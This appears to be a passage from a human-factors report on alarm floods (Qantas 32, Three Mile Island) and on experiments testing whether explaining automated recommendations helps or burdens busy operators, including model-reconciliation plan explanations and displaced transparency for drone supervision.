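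The aircraft was still controllable and had plenty of fuel, so the crew asked air traffic control for about 30 minutes to circle near Singapore while they worked through the list. They finished it 36 minutes after the first message, then spent another seven minutes reviewing what still worked. The initial procedures took about 50 minutes altogether, and the aircraft landed an hour and 45 minutes after the engine failed. At Three Mile Island, the operators had cut off most of their reactor's cooling water well before their emergency had lasted that long.

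The crew also had five pilots in the cockpit that day, rather than the two an A380 needs, because the airline was checking one of its check captains and a relief pilot was on board. Together, they had more than 72,000 hours of flying experience. The captain flew, mostly on autopilot, and the first officer worked through the procedures. The others calculated the landing distance, spoke to the passengers and went into the cabin to inspect the wing. The ATSB credits the pilots with sharing out the work well, but it did not test how two pilots would have managed.

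Knowing the aircraft helped them judge the messages. When a warning about the Yellow hydraulic system came up, they knew that the two engines on the undamaged right side powered it, so they suspected that ECAM had failed. They checked the engine and hydraulic displays, discussed it for some time and decided to trust the messages. But they did not follow every instruction. They stopped transferring fuel between tanks because they were unsure whether the fuel system was intact. They also took care to understand each display before acting on it, and at one point the fuel display stayed up for eight minutes.

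The pilots still missed an emergency call from the cabin crew, who had seen fuel escaping from the damaged wing. The call sounded a horn and lit a lamp on the overhead panel, but the pilots took the horn for another ECAM warning and cancelled it. They learned of the leak only when the second officer went to look. While they were busy, they also received a message from the airline, which they had time to acknowledge but not to answer. The ATSB found that the missed call did not make the flight unsafe but had delayed potentially important information.

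In at least one case, more explanation could have helped the crew. The pilots who calculated the landing distance entered nine failed systems and the maximum landing weight, and the software returned "no result". When they entered the actual weight, which was 41 tonnes higher, it calculated that the aircraft could stop with 100 metres of runway to spare. The software applied an extra safety margin for each failed system if the aircraft was at or below the maximum landing weight, but applied the margin only once if it was heavier, so a heavier aircraft could seem to need less runway. A line giving the reason for "no result" might have saved the pilots a calculation, and they would have read it because they needed the answer. Airbus later calculated that with maximum braking the aircraft could have stopped in 2,300 metres on the 4,000-metre runway.

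Qantas 32 is good evidence that a skilled crew can work through a very large number of messages when the aircraft stays stable and they have time and extra people to help. It would be a poor basis for planning the workload of a single operator whose drones have a few minutes of fuel left.

### What accident reports can't tell us

Accident investigators see a biased sample, because nobody investigates the ordinary days when operators use the same displays without trouble. Suppose a control room has twenty alarm floods in a year and its operators cope with nineteen. The twentieth ends in an accident, and investigators report that the alarm system overwhelmed the operators. They may be right, but readers can't tell from their report whether operators fail in one flood out of twenty or in nearly all of them. The President's Commission thought the control room at Three Mile Island might be adequate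 for normal operation, but called it seriously deficient under accident conditions.

Investigators also know which messages mattered. At Three Mile Island, the pipe below the stuck valve reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure stated that 200°F indicated an open valve. The shift supervisor had a reason, though a mistaken one, to dismiss a reading that looks like a plain warning in hindsight. A slight leak had kept the pipe close to 200°F for some time before the accident, and he expected it to stay hot for a while after the valve had opened.

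Because several things went wrong at once, we cannot tell from any report how the crew would have done with half as many alarms, or with the same alarms and better training. Separating these causes requires experiments that change only one at a time. We also have incomplete evidence of what crews were reading and thinking. The cockpit voice recorder on Qantas 32 kept only the last two hours of sound. One engine would not shut down for about three hours after landing, so the recorder kept running and overwrote the pilots' conversations from the emergency. The ATSB had to reconstruct the sequence of messages from computer records and the pilots' recollections.

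## Experiments on giving explanations while operators work

Researchers have given people the same task with different amounts of explanation and compared the results. In some experiments, people with more information decided faster, made fewer mistakes and found the work easier, but in others they found it harder and performed no better. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes an earlier review of five experiments. The reviewers saw signs that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but performance did not rise consistently with transparency.

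The experiments differ most obviously in their tasks. Some participants judged one recommendation at a time and had nothing else to do. Others supervised several vehicles or systems at once, so reading an explanation left them less time for other work. Explanations tended to help with single recommendations and hurt people who had several tasks, but not consistently enough for designers to decide whether to provide them from the task alone.

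### One recommendation at a time

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students each choose unmanned vehicles for 200 simulated missions. For each mission, the student had to pick the better of two vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. The weights of these criteria changed between missions, and conditions such as rain could raise or lower a vehicle's scores. Software called the Recommender proposed one vehicle (plan A), and the student then had 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other (plan B). The Recommender was right on 75% of the missions, and the students knew it could be wrong.

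Each student completed 100 missions with a low-transparency screen and 100 with a high-transparency screen. The low-transparency screen showed only how much weight the Recommender gave each criterion. The high-transparency screen also marked which vehicle the Recommender rated higher on each criterion, and bar charts showed how it had adjusted the scores for rain and other conditions. If the Recommender had not accounted for rain, the rain symbol was missing from the chart, so a student who compared the chart with the map could catch the mistake. The researchers also included some mistakes that did not change the best choice, so that students couldn't rely on rejecting the advice whenever they found an error.

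With the high-transparency screen, students accepted correct advice more often and reached correct decisions faster, but they did not reject wrong advice more often. They also reported a slightly lower workload when rating it from 1 to 10 after each mission.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, indicates the size of the gain. Participants accepted 94% of correct recommendations with high transparency and 88% with medium transparency, and again transparency made no overall difference to how often they rejected wrong ones. If software is right on 75 missions out of 100, this increase means four or five more correct decisions, all on those 75 missions. On the other 25, the operator is as likely as before to accept a wrong recommendation.

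Other experiments with similar tasks mostly agree. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite Mercado and colleagues (2016) and Stowers and colleagues (2020), who found that transparency made people more accurate without slowing them down or raising their workload. Chen, the first author of the SAT report, worked on both experiments. Many of the other experiments come from Loft's group at the University of Western Australia and use much the same vehicle-choosing task, so they are not fully independent of one another.

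### Why wrong advice still gets through

The students in the 2024 experiment became better at telling good advice from bad, and also readier to agree with the Recommender. When the Recommender was wrong, the first change should have made them reject its advice more often, and the second less often. These effects roughly cancelled out, so the students accepted more correct advice without accepting much more wrong advice.

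In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people given more transparency accepted more wrong advice and became worse at telling good advice from bad. Explanations can also increase people's trust in a system without changing how they use it. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants rated their trust in an automated aid at 5.49 out of 7 when it came with an explanation and 5.03 when it didn't. They followed its advice 88% of the time with the explanation and 86% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the aid was wrong, they still followed it 71% of the time, and the explanation didn't change this.

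In most of these experiments, explanations only helped operators accept good advice, which is half of what Chen and colleagues wanted from transparency. This is useful if operators tend to reject good advice, but much less useful if their main job is to catch the rare recommendation that would crash a drone.

A neat chart may discourage checking. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, point out that decision aids can reduce how much operators evaluate a problem for themselves. A student who sees three complete-looking bar charts may feel that someone has already done the checking, but would still have to look at the map to spot a missing rain symbol.

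### Showing how sure the system is

A confidence label seems a simple way to tell operators when to look closely. About half of the students in the 2024 experiment saw one next to each recommendation. They learned in training that "highly confident" meant a 90% chance of being right and "somewhat confident" meant 60%.

The students who saw the labels used them. On missions labelled "somewhat confident", they rejected more advice, both correct and incorrect, took longer to decide and rated their workload higher. But overall they did no better than the students who saw no labels.

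The percentages help explain this. With only two vehicles to choose from, advice that has a 60% chance of being right is still better than the alternative. A student who can't tell whether a recommendation is wrong should therefore accept it, whatever its label. The label can improve decisions only if it prompts the student to look more closely and the student then finds the error. In this experiment, the high-transparency screen did not help students make better use of the low-confidence warnings.

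McGuirl and Sarter (2006) got a better result with pilots dealing with ice forming on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. However, according to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting it. Some pilots did this, even when the advice was correct.

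In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) also tested confidence estimates, using a simplified task of avoiding collisions between ships. Showing the estimates alongside the aid's recommendations brought no benefit.

### Less time to decide

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024), tested whether more transparency helps people cope with time pressure. They used the vehicle-choosing task and gave people either 25 or 12 seconds per mission. With 12 seconds, people used the automation less accurately and rated their workload higher. More transparency made them more accurate and raised their trust in the software, but it did not reduce the harm from the shorter limit.

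These findings are consistent with explanations being useful under time pressure. Suppose that cutting the time limit to 12 seconds reduces correct decisions by 10 out of 100, and that a transparent screen adds 5 at either limit. People with the transparent screen would do better than people without it at either limit, but the shorter limit would reduce both groups' correct decisions by about the same amount. The transparent screen would be worth having, but a designer could not use it to justify giving operators less time.

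In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024), Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system that avoids collisions and groundings. When the system was more transparent, the navigators had better situation awareness and no higher workload, but they took longer to understand the information.

This delay would matter more outside the experiment, where other messages may be waiting. Three extra seconds of reading are harmless to someone with one ship to think about, but for the operator with eight vehicles, they would almost triple the average time to complete a message if she is already busy 60% of the time. The time that students saved with bar charts would likewise matter more when other messages are waiting. Designers therefore need to know whether a particular explanation speeds up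 or slows down the people who will use it, and the experiments with single recommendations have found both effects.

### Several tasks at once

The clearest case of explanations making work feel harder comes from a fishing game. The US Navy was considering software that could stand in for crew members in training for tactical coordinators, who direct the crew of the P-8A patrol aircraft. The instructor would have to follow what the software was doing while assessing the student. In *Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency*, Bond, Glenister and colleagues (2021) built the fishing game with similar demands and tested it on 45 people, most of whom had no special expertise.

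Each player worked with five drones to catch particular fish within a time limit. Two drones obeyed spoken commands, and the other three reported the size, pattern and movement of the fish. A sea monster wandered the map and jammed the drones' sensors. The researchers assigned each player to one of three levels of transparency. If a drone could not drop its line, it reported "Error" at the lowest level, "Error, Deployment" at the middle level, and "Error, Deployment, out of spotted bait" at the highest. At the lowest level, the written record of messages also left out which drone had spoken, when it spoke and where it was.

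After the last round, players rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a standard questionnaire about six aspects of workload, including mental demand and time pressure. Players at the highest level of transparency reported a higher workload than players at the lowest. They did not catch more of the right fish or answer questions about the situation more accurately.

Bond and colleagues think the drones talked too much. The long reports came in a constant stream, and players had to wait for a gap before they could give a command. Unlike someone reading a screen, someone sharing a voice channel can't skip a sentence and has to wait for it to end. The result may therefore apply more to spoken reports than to explanations in general.

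The detailed reports may also have had benefits that did not show in the main scores. Players at the lowest level used more fishing supplies than the others, and players at the highest level never caught a wrong fish. These differences came from a series of extra comparisons, so some may be due to chance. The groups were also small, with 14 to 16 players each, and almost nobody caught all the fish, which would make any effect on performance harder to detect.

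Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, found that explanations could help people with several tasks. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles, two of them unmanned, while watching camera images for targets and receiving messages from a commander. They also decided whether to accept new routes that a software agent suggested. Wright and colleagues wanted to know when people would become complacent and accept bad suggestions without checking them enough.

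In the first of two experiments, the map showed possible trouble on the convoy's current route but nothing about the suggested alternative. Participants who saw the agent's reasoning were less complacent, but when the researchers added ambiguous information, complacency increased and performance fell. In the second experiment, the map showed possible trouble on both routes, and the agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency, probably because participants could already see much of the same information on the map. Ambiguous information again seemed to encourage complacency, and this time participants decided faster but performed worse, so a shorter decision time is not enough to show that an explanation helped.

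Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft (2023) tested the role of other tasks more directly by adding a second, non-automated task to the vehicle-choosing task. More transparency still made people more accurate, without slowing their decisions or raising their rated workload. This is evidence against a general rule that explanations hurt anyone doing more than one task.

Studies with professionals don't support such a rule either. Professional operators often monitor automation in case they have to step in, rather than just waiting for recommendations. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft base this point partly on experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson (2021) ran in nuclear control room simulators. They report that studies with experts in realistic settings, including nuclear plants, self-driving cars and ships, have generally found better performance with more transparency.

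But they also caution, based on the nuclear experiments, that making automation more transparent across a whole control room can change how the crew divides its tasks and works together, with unintended effects on performance. It is fairly simple to do this for one component, such as the controller for a single pump.

### The Army aviator study

A recent US Army experiment seems at first to be the strongest evidence against showing explanations during busy work. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators had to do four computer tasks at once: turn off warning lights within five seconds, retune radios when they heard their call sign, keep a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and pump fuel between tanks.

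Software could take over any of the four tasks, performing them at about 80% to 85% of a full score. It estimated the aviator's workload from what was happening in the simulation. When the estimate rose too high, the software either suggested handing over a task or took one over without asking. The researchers also varied the display. The "opaque" version showed only the switches for the automation, while the "transparent" version added a panel showing the workload estimate and the thresholds at which the software would act. Every aviator worked for ten minutes under each of the four combinations of handover method and display.

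Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display raised workload (p = .002, η² = .35). The p-value means that chance alone would produce a difference this large in about two of every thousand such experiments, and the η² indicates a large effect. They also conclude that the opaque display helped aviators better understand the situation and anticipate what would happen next. They recommend opaque displays for demanding flights, with explanations in training and rehearsal or when a pilot asks for them.

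The detailed results don't support most of this. The aviators' NASA-TLX workload ratings averaged about 61 out of 100 with both displays, and the workload ratings they gave every 30 seconds during the task did not differ reliably either.

Only two of the ten workload measures differed clearly between the displays when the researchers analysed each one separately, and both appear to favour the transparent display. One measured how efficiently the aviators handled the four tasks together, and the other measured how well they dealt with the warning lights. Vogl and colleagues list both scores with a minus sign so that a higher number always means more workload. Without the minus sign, multitasking efficiency was 0.62 and 0.64 in the two opaque conditions and 0.76 and 0.83 in the two transparent ones. The average warning-light score was about 65 with the opaque display and 67 with the transparent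 one. However, they write that transparency made both worse, so either their table or their text has the direction wrong.

The p = .002 result comes from a test that combined all ten measures into seven principal components, which are weighted mixtures of the original measures. This kind of test can show that the two displays produced different patterns of results, but it can't show by itself which pattern involved more work, because a principal component describes the data equally well with its plus and minus signs reversed.

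The results on situation awareness are also mixed. The researchers froze the simulation at intervals and asked questions such as which tasks the software had taken over and how many seconds remained until the next workload rating. These are the average scores, where 1 is perfect:

| | Opaque, software takes over | Opaque, aviator decides | Transparent, software takes over | Transparent, aviator decides |
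|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the situation | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Foreseeing what comes next | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The pilots' understanding was better with the opaque display, mainly when the software took over tasks without asking. When the pilots made the decision themselves, their understanding was nearly the same with both displays. Their foresight was much better with the transparent display, although the study's summary states the opposite.

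The panel also let the aviators adjust, to some extent, how the software made its decisions, so any benefit may have come from the extra control rather than the information. The recommendation to keep explanations for training may still be sensible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it because it compared two displays during a task and did not test any explanation given in training.

### Rated workload and measured workload

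An explanation can make people feel busier without hurting their work, or take up their attention without their noticing. Researchers therefore need objective measures as well as ratings. The main experiments compare as follows:

| Experiment | People and task | Rated workload with more transparency | Other results with more transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft | 131 students, one recommendation at a time, 25 seconds each | slightly lower | more correct advice accepted, faster correct decisions |
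| Tatasciore and Loft | the same kind of task, 25 or 12 seconds | no difference | better accuracy, same harm from haste |
| van de Merwe and colleagues | 34 navigators interpreting a collision-avoidance system | no increase | better awareness, slower comprehension |
| Bond and colleagues | 45 people, five drones, timed rounds | higher | no difference in catch or awareness |
| Vogl and colleagues | 24 aviators, four tasks at once, ten-minute blocks | no difference | apparently better multitasking, better foresight, worse understanding |

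Only Bond and colleagues found higher workload ratings, and they did not measure workload objectively. Their players rated their workload once, after seven rounds, and each player saw only one level of transparency. People use rating scales differently, so part of the difference between such small groups could be due to who was in each group. The students and aviators each saw both kinds of display, which removes most of this problem.

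Pupil size is one objective measure of workload, because pupils widen with mental effort. The review of five experiments mentioned that transparency might increase workload, based on pupil size in one of them. In Vogl and colleagues' study, however, the aviators' pupils widened less with the transparent display (5% to 6% over their resting size) than with the opaque one (8% to 10%), though the difference was not statistically reliable after the researchers corrected for the number of measures they tested. Pupils also respond to light, and an extra panel changes the screen's brightness, so the researchers measured resting pupils with both displays to try to correct for this.

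Performance on other tasks is probably more informative for designers. If reading an explanation takes up attention, the operator should be slower to notice a warning light or retune a radio. The aviators' scores show no such effect. Decision time is also useful because it is the closest measure to handling time in the queue model, but it leaves out the time people need to return to their previous task.

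### When an explanation replaces other work

The number of tasks does not explain the results well. A better explanation may be that reasons help when they spare the operator some checking, and hurt when they give her one more thing to follow. This can be put as a simple calculation. Suppose that reading an explanation takes *r* seconds, that checking the system's decision without it takes *c* seconds, and that the operator would otherwise check a share *p* of all decisions. If the explanation fully replaces the check, it saves time on average when

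*p* × *c* > *r*

If an explanation takes 6 seconds to read and a decision takes 15 seconds to check, reading explanations saves the operator time only if she would otherwise have checked more than 40% of the decisions. Each explanation saves her 9 seconds if she would have checked every decision, but adds an average of 3 seconds if she would have checked one in five.

The students who chose vehicles had to assess every recommendation, and doing so by hand meant comparing weighted scores and adjusting them for the weather. Here *p* was close to 1 and *c* was large, so it makes sense that the bar charts saved them time. Bond and colleagues' players heard a stream of reports, many of which they probably had no reason to question. The reports saved them little checking, and they had to listen to each one.

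Operators can reduce the burden of on-screen explanations by ignoring those they don't need. However, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that letting people choose how much they saw made them no more accurate than showing them a fixed amount.

The calculation fits other experiments less well. In Wright and colleagues' first experiment, the map showed nothing about the alternative route, so people could not have found the information in the agent's reasoning for themselves. The reasoning helped them make better decisions rather than save time. The aviators' panel seems only to have given them more to look at, since they did not need a graph of their own workload to turn off a warning light. By the calculation, it should have hurt their performance, but their scores appear to have improved. They may have ignored the panel when they were busy, or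 used it to adjust the automation.

The calculation also holds only if an explanation is as good as a check, which the experiments on wrong advice give reason to doubt. An operator who accepts the software's reasons saves the time of checking but may lose the chance to discover that the software missed something. An explanation can replace a check only if it makes such mistakes easy to see. In the vehicle-choosing task, the software's mistakes were visible in the charts, and students still didn't catch more of them.

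Researchers chose most of these tasks for other reasons, and the hypothesis about checking came afterwards. To test it properly, they would have to record how often people check decisions without an explanation, and see whether explanations save the most time on the tasks where people check most.

### The same kind of information before the task

In Pharmer and colleagues' other experiment with the ship task, participants read beforehand which features of the situation the aid used to make its recommendations. They followed the aid's advice more often as a result, and they performed better.

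This is encouraging for anyone who wants to explain a system before operators start work, because the explanation took up none of their time during the task. But the two experiments do not show that the earlier timing caused the result. The instructions described how the aid worked in general, while the confidence estimates concerned each recommendation, so the instructions may have been more useful because of their content. A fair comparison would give operators the same general description, one group before the task and another during it.

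## The case for moving information out of the mission

Christopher Miller, who studies how people delegate work to automation, argues that operators could learn much of what they now read during a mission either before it starts or after it ends. He calls this displaced transparency. If the drone operator knows from training how the planning software weighs distance against equipment, she doesn't need to read about it during a storm. She can find out why drone 3 turned south after it lands. Studies support parts of the idea, but no published experiment appears to have tested it as a whole.

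### How the argument developed

Miller pointed out in 2014 that operators who keep track of everything their automation does, and why, use up the attention they had hoped to save. A team of people and machines can therefore save effort only if its members do not tell each other everything.

Four years later, he presented this as a dilemma. Experiments had often found that transparency improves situation awareness, trust and performance. But organisations often introduce automation because operators are already busy, so an operator may have the least time for the information when she needs it most. Sometimes an enemy jams the radio and the information can't reach her at all, or her spacecraft is so far away that signals arrive late.

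Miller thought that researchers had rarely looked for the burden that transparency places on overloaded operators, or had looked with coarse tools such as the NASA-TLX questionnaire. Most experiments on explanations during a task found no increase in rated workload, but few of the participants had as much to do as an operator in an emergency. His argument is therefore strongest for short periods of overload and much weaker for a quiet shift.

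Miller took his solution from the way people manage other people. A supervisor whose staff work out of sight agrees on goals and methods with them beforehand and goes over the results afterwards. Entin and Serfaty's research on team training suggests that well-practised teams can also manage with little talk during the work. Miller uses "a priori" for information that people get before the action, through training, planning or discussion, and "a posteriori" for information that they get afterwards, through explanations and debriefings. The gap between the information and the action can be minutes or years. When the gap is long, planning a mission merges into designing the system and deciding how people will use it.

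A priori transparency helps with the coming mission, while a posteriori transparency comes too late to correct anything and is useful only if the operator will work with the same system again. For example, she might learn in a debriefing that the software tends to finish missions quickly rather than spend time on doubtful sightings. On the next flight, she can predict what it will do with a blurred image, even if she would have chosen differently. By 2021, Miller was arguing for a "lifecycle perspective", in which each mission prepares the operator for the next one.

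Moving information also changes how often people have to read it. If a general rule takes a minute to learn and saves 6 seconds of reading on each later message, the operator recovers that minute after ten messages. If eight vehicles together send four messages a minute, that takes two and a half minutes. But a briefing has to cover problems that may never occur, whereas messages during the mission cover only what has happened. If she spends a minute on each of twenty possible problems and only one occurs, she has studied the other nineteen for nothing. This may still be worthwhile, because she can spare a minute in the briefing room much more easily than a minute in the storm. Miller acknowledges that nobody has worked out how much planning is too much.

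### A reconnaissance flight with hardly any messages

Miller illustrates the argument with a drone that flies a simple reconnaissance mission. The supervisor and the drone's planning system agree on this schedule before take-off:

| Time since start | What the drone should be doing |
|---|---|
| 0:00 to 1:00 | Ingress: flying to the search area |
| 1:00 to 2:00 | Searching |
| From 2:00, if it has detected a target | Monitoring the target for an hour |
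| From 2:00, if it has not | Flying to the exit point |

At minute 45, the supervisor has received no messages. She can still work out that the drone is on its way to the search area and roughly where it is (SAT level 1). She also knows that it is flying there to search (level 2) and that it will start searching in 15 minutes (level 3). If she had joined the mission then without seeing the plan, she would have needed a message for each of these.

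At 2:10, the drone sends the word "monitoring". Under the agreed rule, it monitors only if it has detected a target, so the supervisor can infer that it has detected one, why it is behaving this way and where it will probably be for the next 50 minutes. Someone who didn't know the rule would learn only what the drone was doing.

The inference can be wrong if the drone's sensors are wrong, though. Suppose that the target is a lost hiker and that one search area in five contains one. The software detects nine out of ten hikers, but it also mistakes a rock or a deer for a hiker in one out of ten empty areas. In 100 flights, it will monitor 18 hikers and 8 rocks or deer, so "monitoring" means a real hiker only 69% of the time. The supervisor can learn these rates before the flight too, but she needs to look at a picture to tell whether a particular detection is a hiker.

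A shared plan can be useful even when it fails. If the drone reports a fuel leak while it is monitoring, the supervisor already knows its approximate position, how far it must fly to get home and that it has detected a target. The message "fuel leak" is enough for her to conclude that the drone will have to stop monitoring.

Miller also considers a teammate who can see everything the drone can see but knows nothing about the mission. This teammate notices a headwind but can't tell whether it matters, while someone who knows the plan realises that the drone will reach the search area late. Raw data therefore can't replace the plan, and a remote supervisor who has the plan may need only a short report of the wind.

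Questions also become shorter. If the supervisor missed the detection, she might ask, "Why are you monitoring?" The plan allows only one reason for monitoring, so her question shows which fact she is missing.

### Explanations as corrections

Miller turned to research on robot planning to explain why this should work. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) objected to systems that justify a plan entirely in their own terms, calling this a soliloquy. They argued that a person needs an explanation when her understanding of the problem differs from the robot's, and that a good explanation corrects the difference that matters.

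They define a model as a list of facts about a planning problem: the starting situation, the goal and, for each action, its cost, the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. The robot plans with its own model, R. The person judges the plan with H, her understanding of R. A plan is optimal in a model if it reaches the goal there and no other plan does so at a lower cost. If the robot's plan is optimal in R but not in H, it looks wrong to her, because she sees a lower-cost plan or thinks the robot's plan can't work.

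An explanation is a set of changes to H, each of which brings it closer to R. If the changes produce a new model H′ in which

cost of the robot's plan in H′ = lowest cost of any plan in H′

then the explanation is complete, and the person has no reason left to prefer another plan. A minimally complete explanation achieves this with the fewest changes. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a later book from the same research group, keeps essentially this definition.

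The 2017 paper's example is a wheeled robot called Fetch, which may topple if it drives without first tucking in its arm and crouching. Someone asks it to carry a block to another place. She expects it to pick up the block, move, and put it down. The robot plans four actions: pick up the block, tuck, move, and put it down. If every action counts equally, the robot's plan is one action longer than the best plan in her model. She needs only one correction, that moving requires a tucked arm. With that correction, her three-action plan no longer works, and the robot's plan is the shortest one that does.

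The person's model still has two errors. She doesn't know that moving also requires crouching, or that the robot crouches automatically when it tucks its arm. If she later learns only the first fact, she will expect a separate crouching action, and the robot's plan will look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second kind of explanation, which stays valid whatever else the person learns about R. In this case, it consists of both facts.

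An operator in a hurry needs the shortest correction that makes sense of the current plan. During training, she has time for the longer explanation, and she will probably need it because she will keep learning about the system.

"Drone 1 has no thermal camera" is a correction of the first kind. The operator's beliefs may also differ from the planning software's model on the wind, the drones' batteries and many other points, but this fact alone makes the choice of drone 3 reasonable.

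Chakraborti and colleagues found that the savings varied across standard planning problems. They made the "human" models by randomly deleting facts from the robot's. In block-stacking and planetary-rover problems with ten differences between the models, the shortest complete explanations needed only one to three corrections. In delivery problems with five differences, the shortest explanations needed four or five corrections, so a person would have to hear about almost every difference.

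Finding the shortest explanation could also be slow. For four block-stacking problems, it took 2 to 19 seconds when the models differed in three facts, and 48 seconds to almost two hours when they differed in ten. Newer computers and methods may be faster, but at these speeds some explanations would have been too late for the mission and ready only for a debriefing.

### What the software would have to know about the operator

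The method works only if the software has H, the person's model. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that it had H in the same computer-readable format as R, but acknowledged that a real system would have to learn H. They also assumed that the person could find the best plan in any model as reliably as the planning software.

The software would have to determine whether the operator in the valley is aware that drone 1 has no thermal camera. It may have a record of displaying this fact at 10:40, but not of whether she read it. Training and planning can make her knowledge more predictable. If every operator has passed a test on which drones carry which cameras, the designers have some basis for leaving the reason out, though they can't be sure that she remembers it in the storm.

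The software's model can also be wrong. Holder, Huang and colleagues, in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, argue that people and artificial agents work better as a team when each understands the other's capabilities, limits and circumstances. If the operator has heard on the radio that walkers have already searched the southern slope, the software's model is the one that needs correcting. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for this by letting the person negotiate in response to an explanation, but their method does not calculate such corrections.

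*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes an approach that depends less on guessing what the operator believes. She asks why the system chose one course of action rather than another, and the system adds her question to the planning problem as a constraint. If she asks why it didn't send drone 1, it can make a new plan that uses drone 1 and let her compare the two plans. This shifts the work to her, since she must notice the problem, ask the question and study a second plan. The approach therefore seems better suited to a planning session than to an emergency.

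The shortest explanation may not be the clearest. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that several explanations of the same plan can tie for shortest, and that people value some of them more than others even though they are equivalent in theory.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the approach on people in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, a follow-up with the same main title as the earlier paper. They first asked 22 students to play a robot in a damaged building and explain its routes to a teammate with an outdated map. Twelve could explain as they liked, and they mostly marked every difference between the two maps. The other ten were told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. People can evidently pick out the corrections that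 matter, but these students mostly did so only when asked to be brief.

In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander outside the building. On each of 12 maps, they saw the robot's route and had to judge whether it was the best one or merely good enough. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for explanations mostly answered correctly. But even when the route was the best one on their own map, participants requested an explanation about a third of the time, although in theory they didn't need one. The researchers attribute this partly to a scoring system that rewarded caution and partly to the effort of working out the best route.

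This is a problem for displaced transparency. An operator may share the system's model completely and still want an explanation because she can't work out the model's consequences quickly enough. Teaching her the rules in advance lets her check a decision, but checking still takes time. The participants also had no other tasks, and the experiment didn't measure their workload, so it can't show how much work such explanations would save a busy operator.

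In the same experiment, the robot could avoid explanations altogether by taking the route the person expected. These routes needed no corrections but had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's own best routes, which needed an average of 2.5 corrections. A compromise needed one correction and had a cost of 8.5. A drone with plenty of fuel might reasonably take a slightly longer route that its operator will recognise, but few drones could manage one with almost three times the cost.

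The definition of a model also helps sort information by when operators can learn it. They can learn what each action requires, and usually the goal, before the mission. A briefing can cover the starting situation, but that information goes out of date once the mission begins. The human experiments used maps that were outdated because rubble had blocked some paths and opened others. Nobody could have taught the commander about that rubble in advance, so the best human evidence for this theory of explanation concerns the kind of fact that is hardest to move out of the mission.

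Some facts can wait until after the mission, and some may then need no explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues noticed that a person who thought a corridor was blocked can correct her own map once the robot has driven through it. An explanation of a plan may therefore be shorter in a debriefing than before the robot carries out the plan.

### Eight vehicles that report only exceptions

When every report came with an explanation, the operator with eight vehicles was busy 80% of the time. Suppose she and the system agree on a plan before the mission, and nine in ten reports would only confirm that a vehicle is following it. If the vehicles send only the exceptions, she receives 0.4 messages a minute instead of four. At 12 seconds each, these take 4.8 seconds of every minute, so her utilisation falls from 80% to 8%. By the queue formula, the mean time to complete a message falls from 60 seconds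 to 13.

The result depends on how many reports are exceptions and how long each one takes:

| What the operator receives | Busy time per minute | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Every report, with an explanation (12 s each) | 48 s | 80% |
| Every report, without an explanation (6 s each) | 24 s | 40% |
| Exceptions only, 1 report in 10 (12 s each) | 4.8 s | 8% |
| The same exceptions, but 30 s each | 12 s | 20% |
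| The same exceptions at 12 s, plus a 2 s confirmation in place of every other report | 12 s | 20% |
| Exceptions only, but 5 reports in 10 (12 s each) | 24 s | 40% |
| Exceptions only, but every report is one (12 s each) | 48 s | 80% |

An exception could well take 30 seconds, because the operator has to learn the context of a vehicle she hasn't been following. But exceptions would have to take two minutes each to make her as busy as she was with all the reports.

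The share of exceptions matters more. At 12 seconds per exception, the operator's utilisation is 80% multiplied by that share. On a calm day the plan holds and she has little to read. In a storm most of the vehicles depart from the plan, so the saving shrinks just when she needs it. If a gust front forces all eight to change course at once, she has as many messages to deal with as before. Preparation helps in that minute only if it also makes each message shorter. If she learned in the briefing that high wind on the ridge sends every vehicle south, "drone 3, wind" may be enough. If that halves the handling time per message, she gets through the burst in half the time.

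Utilisation would also fall to 8% if the designers switched off nine reports in ten without agreeing on any plan. The operator would have just as much free time but would know far less. The figure shows how much time exception reporting saves, but not whether she can correctly infer what the silent vehicles are doing.

### When the plan and the facts differ

At minute 45 of the reconnaissance flight, the supervisor knows what the drone should be doing, but it may be ten minutes behind schedule or down in a field. Miller accepts that if the supervisor hears nothing, her beliefs about the drone can be wrong, and that she has no way of noticing without communication.

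A plan shows only what a person or system ordered, as the valve light at Three Mile Island did. A supervisor who marks the drone's planned position on a map and later reads it as the actual position would make the same mistake as the operators there.

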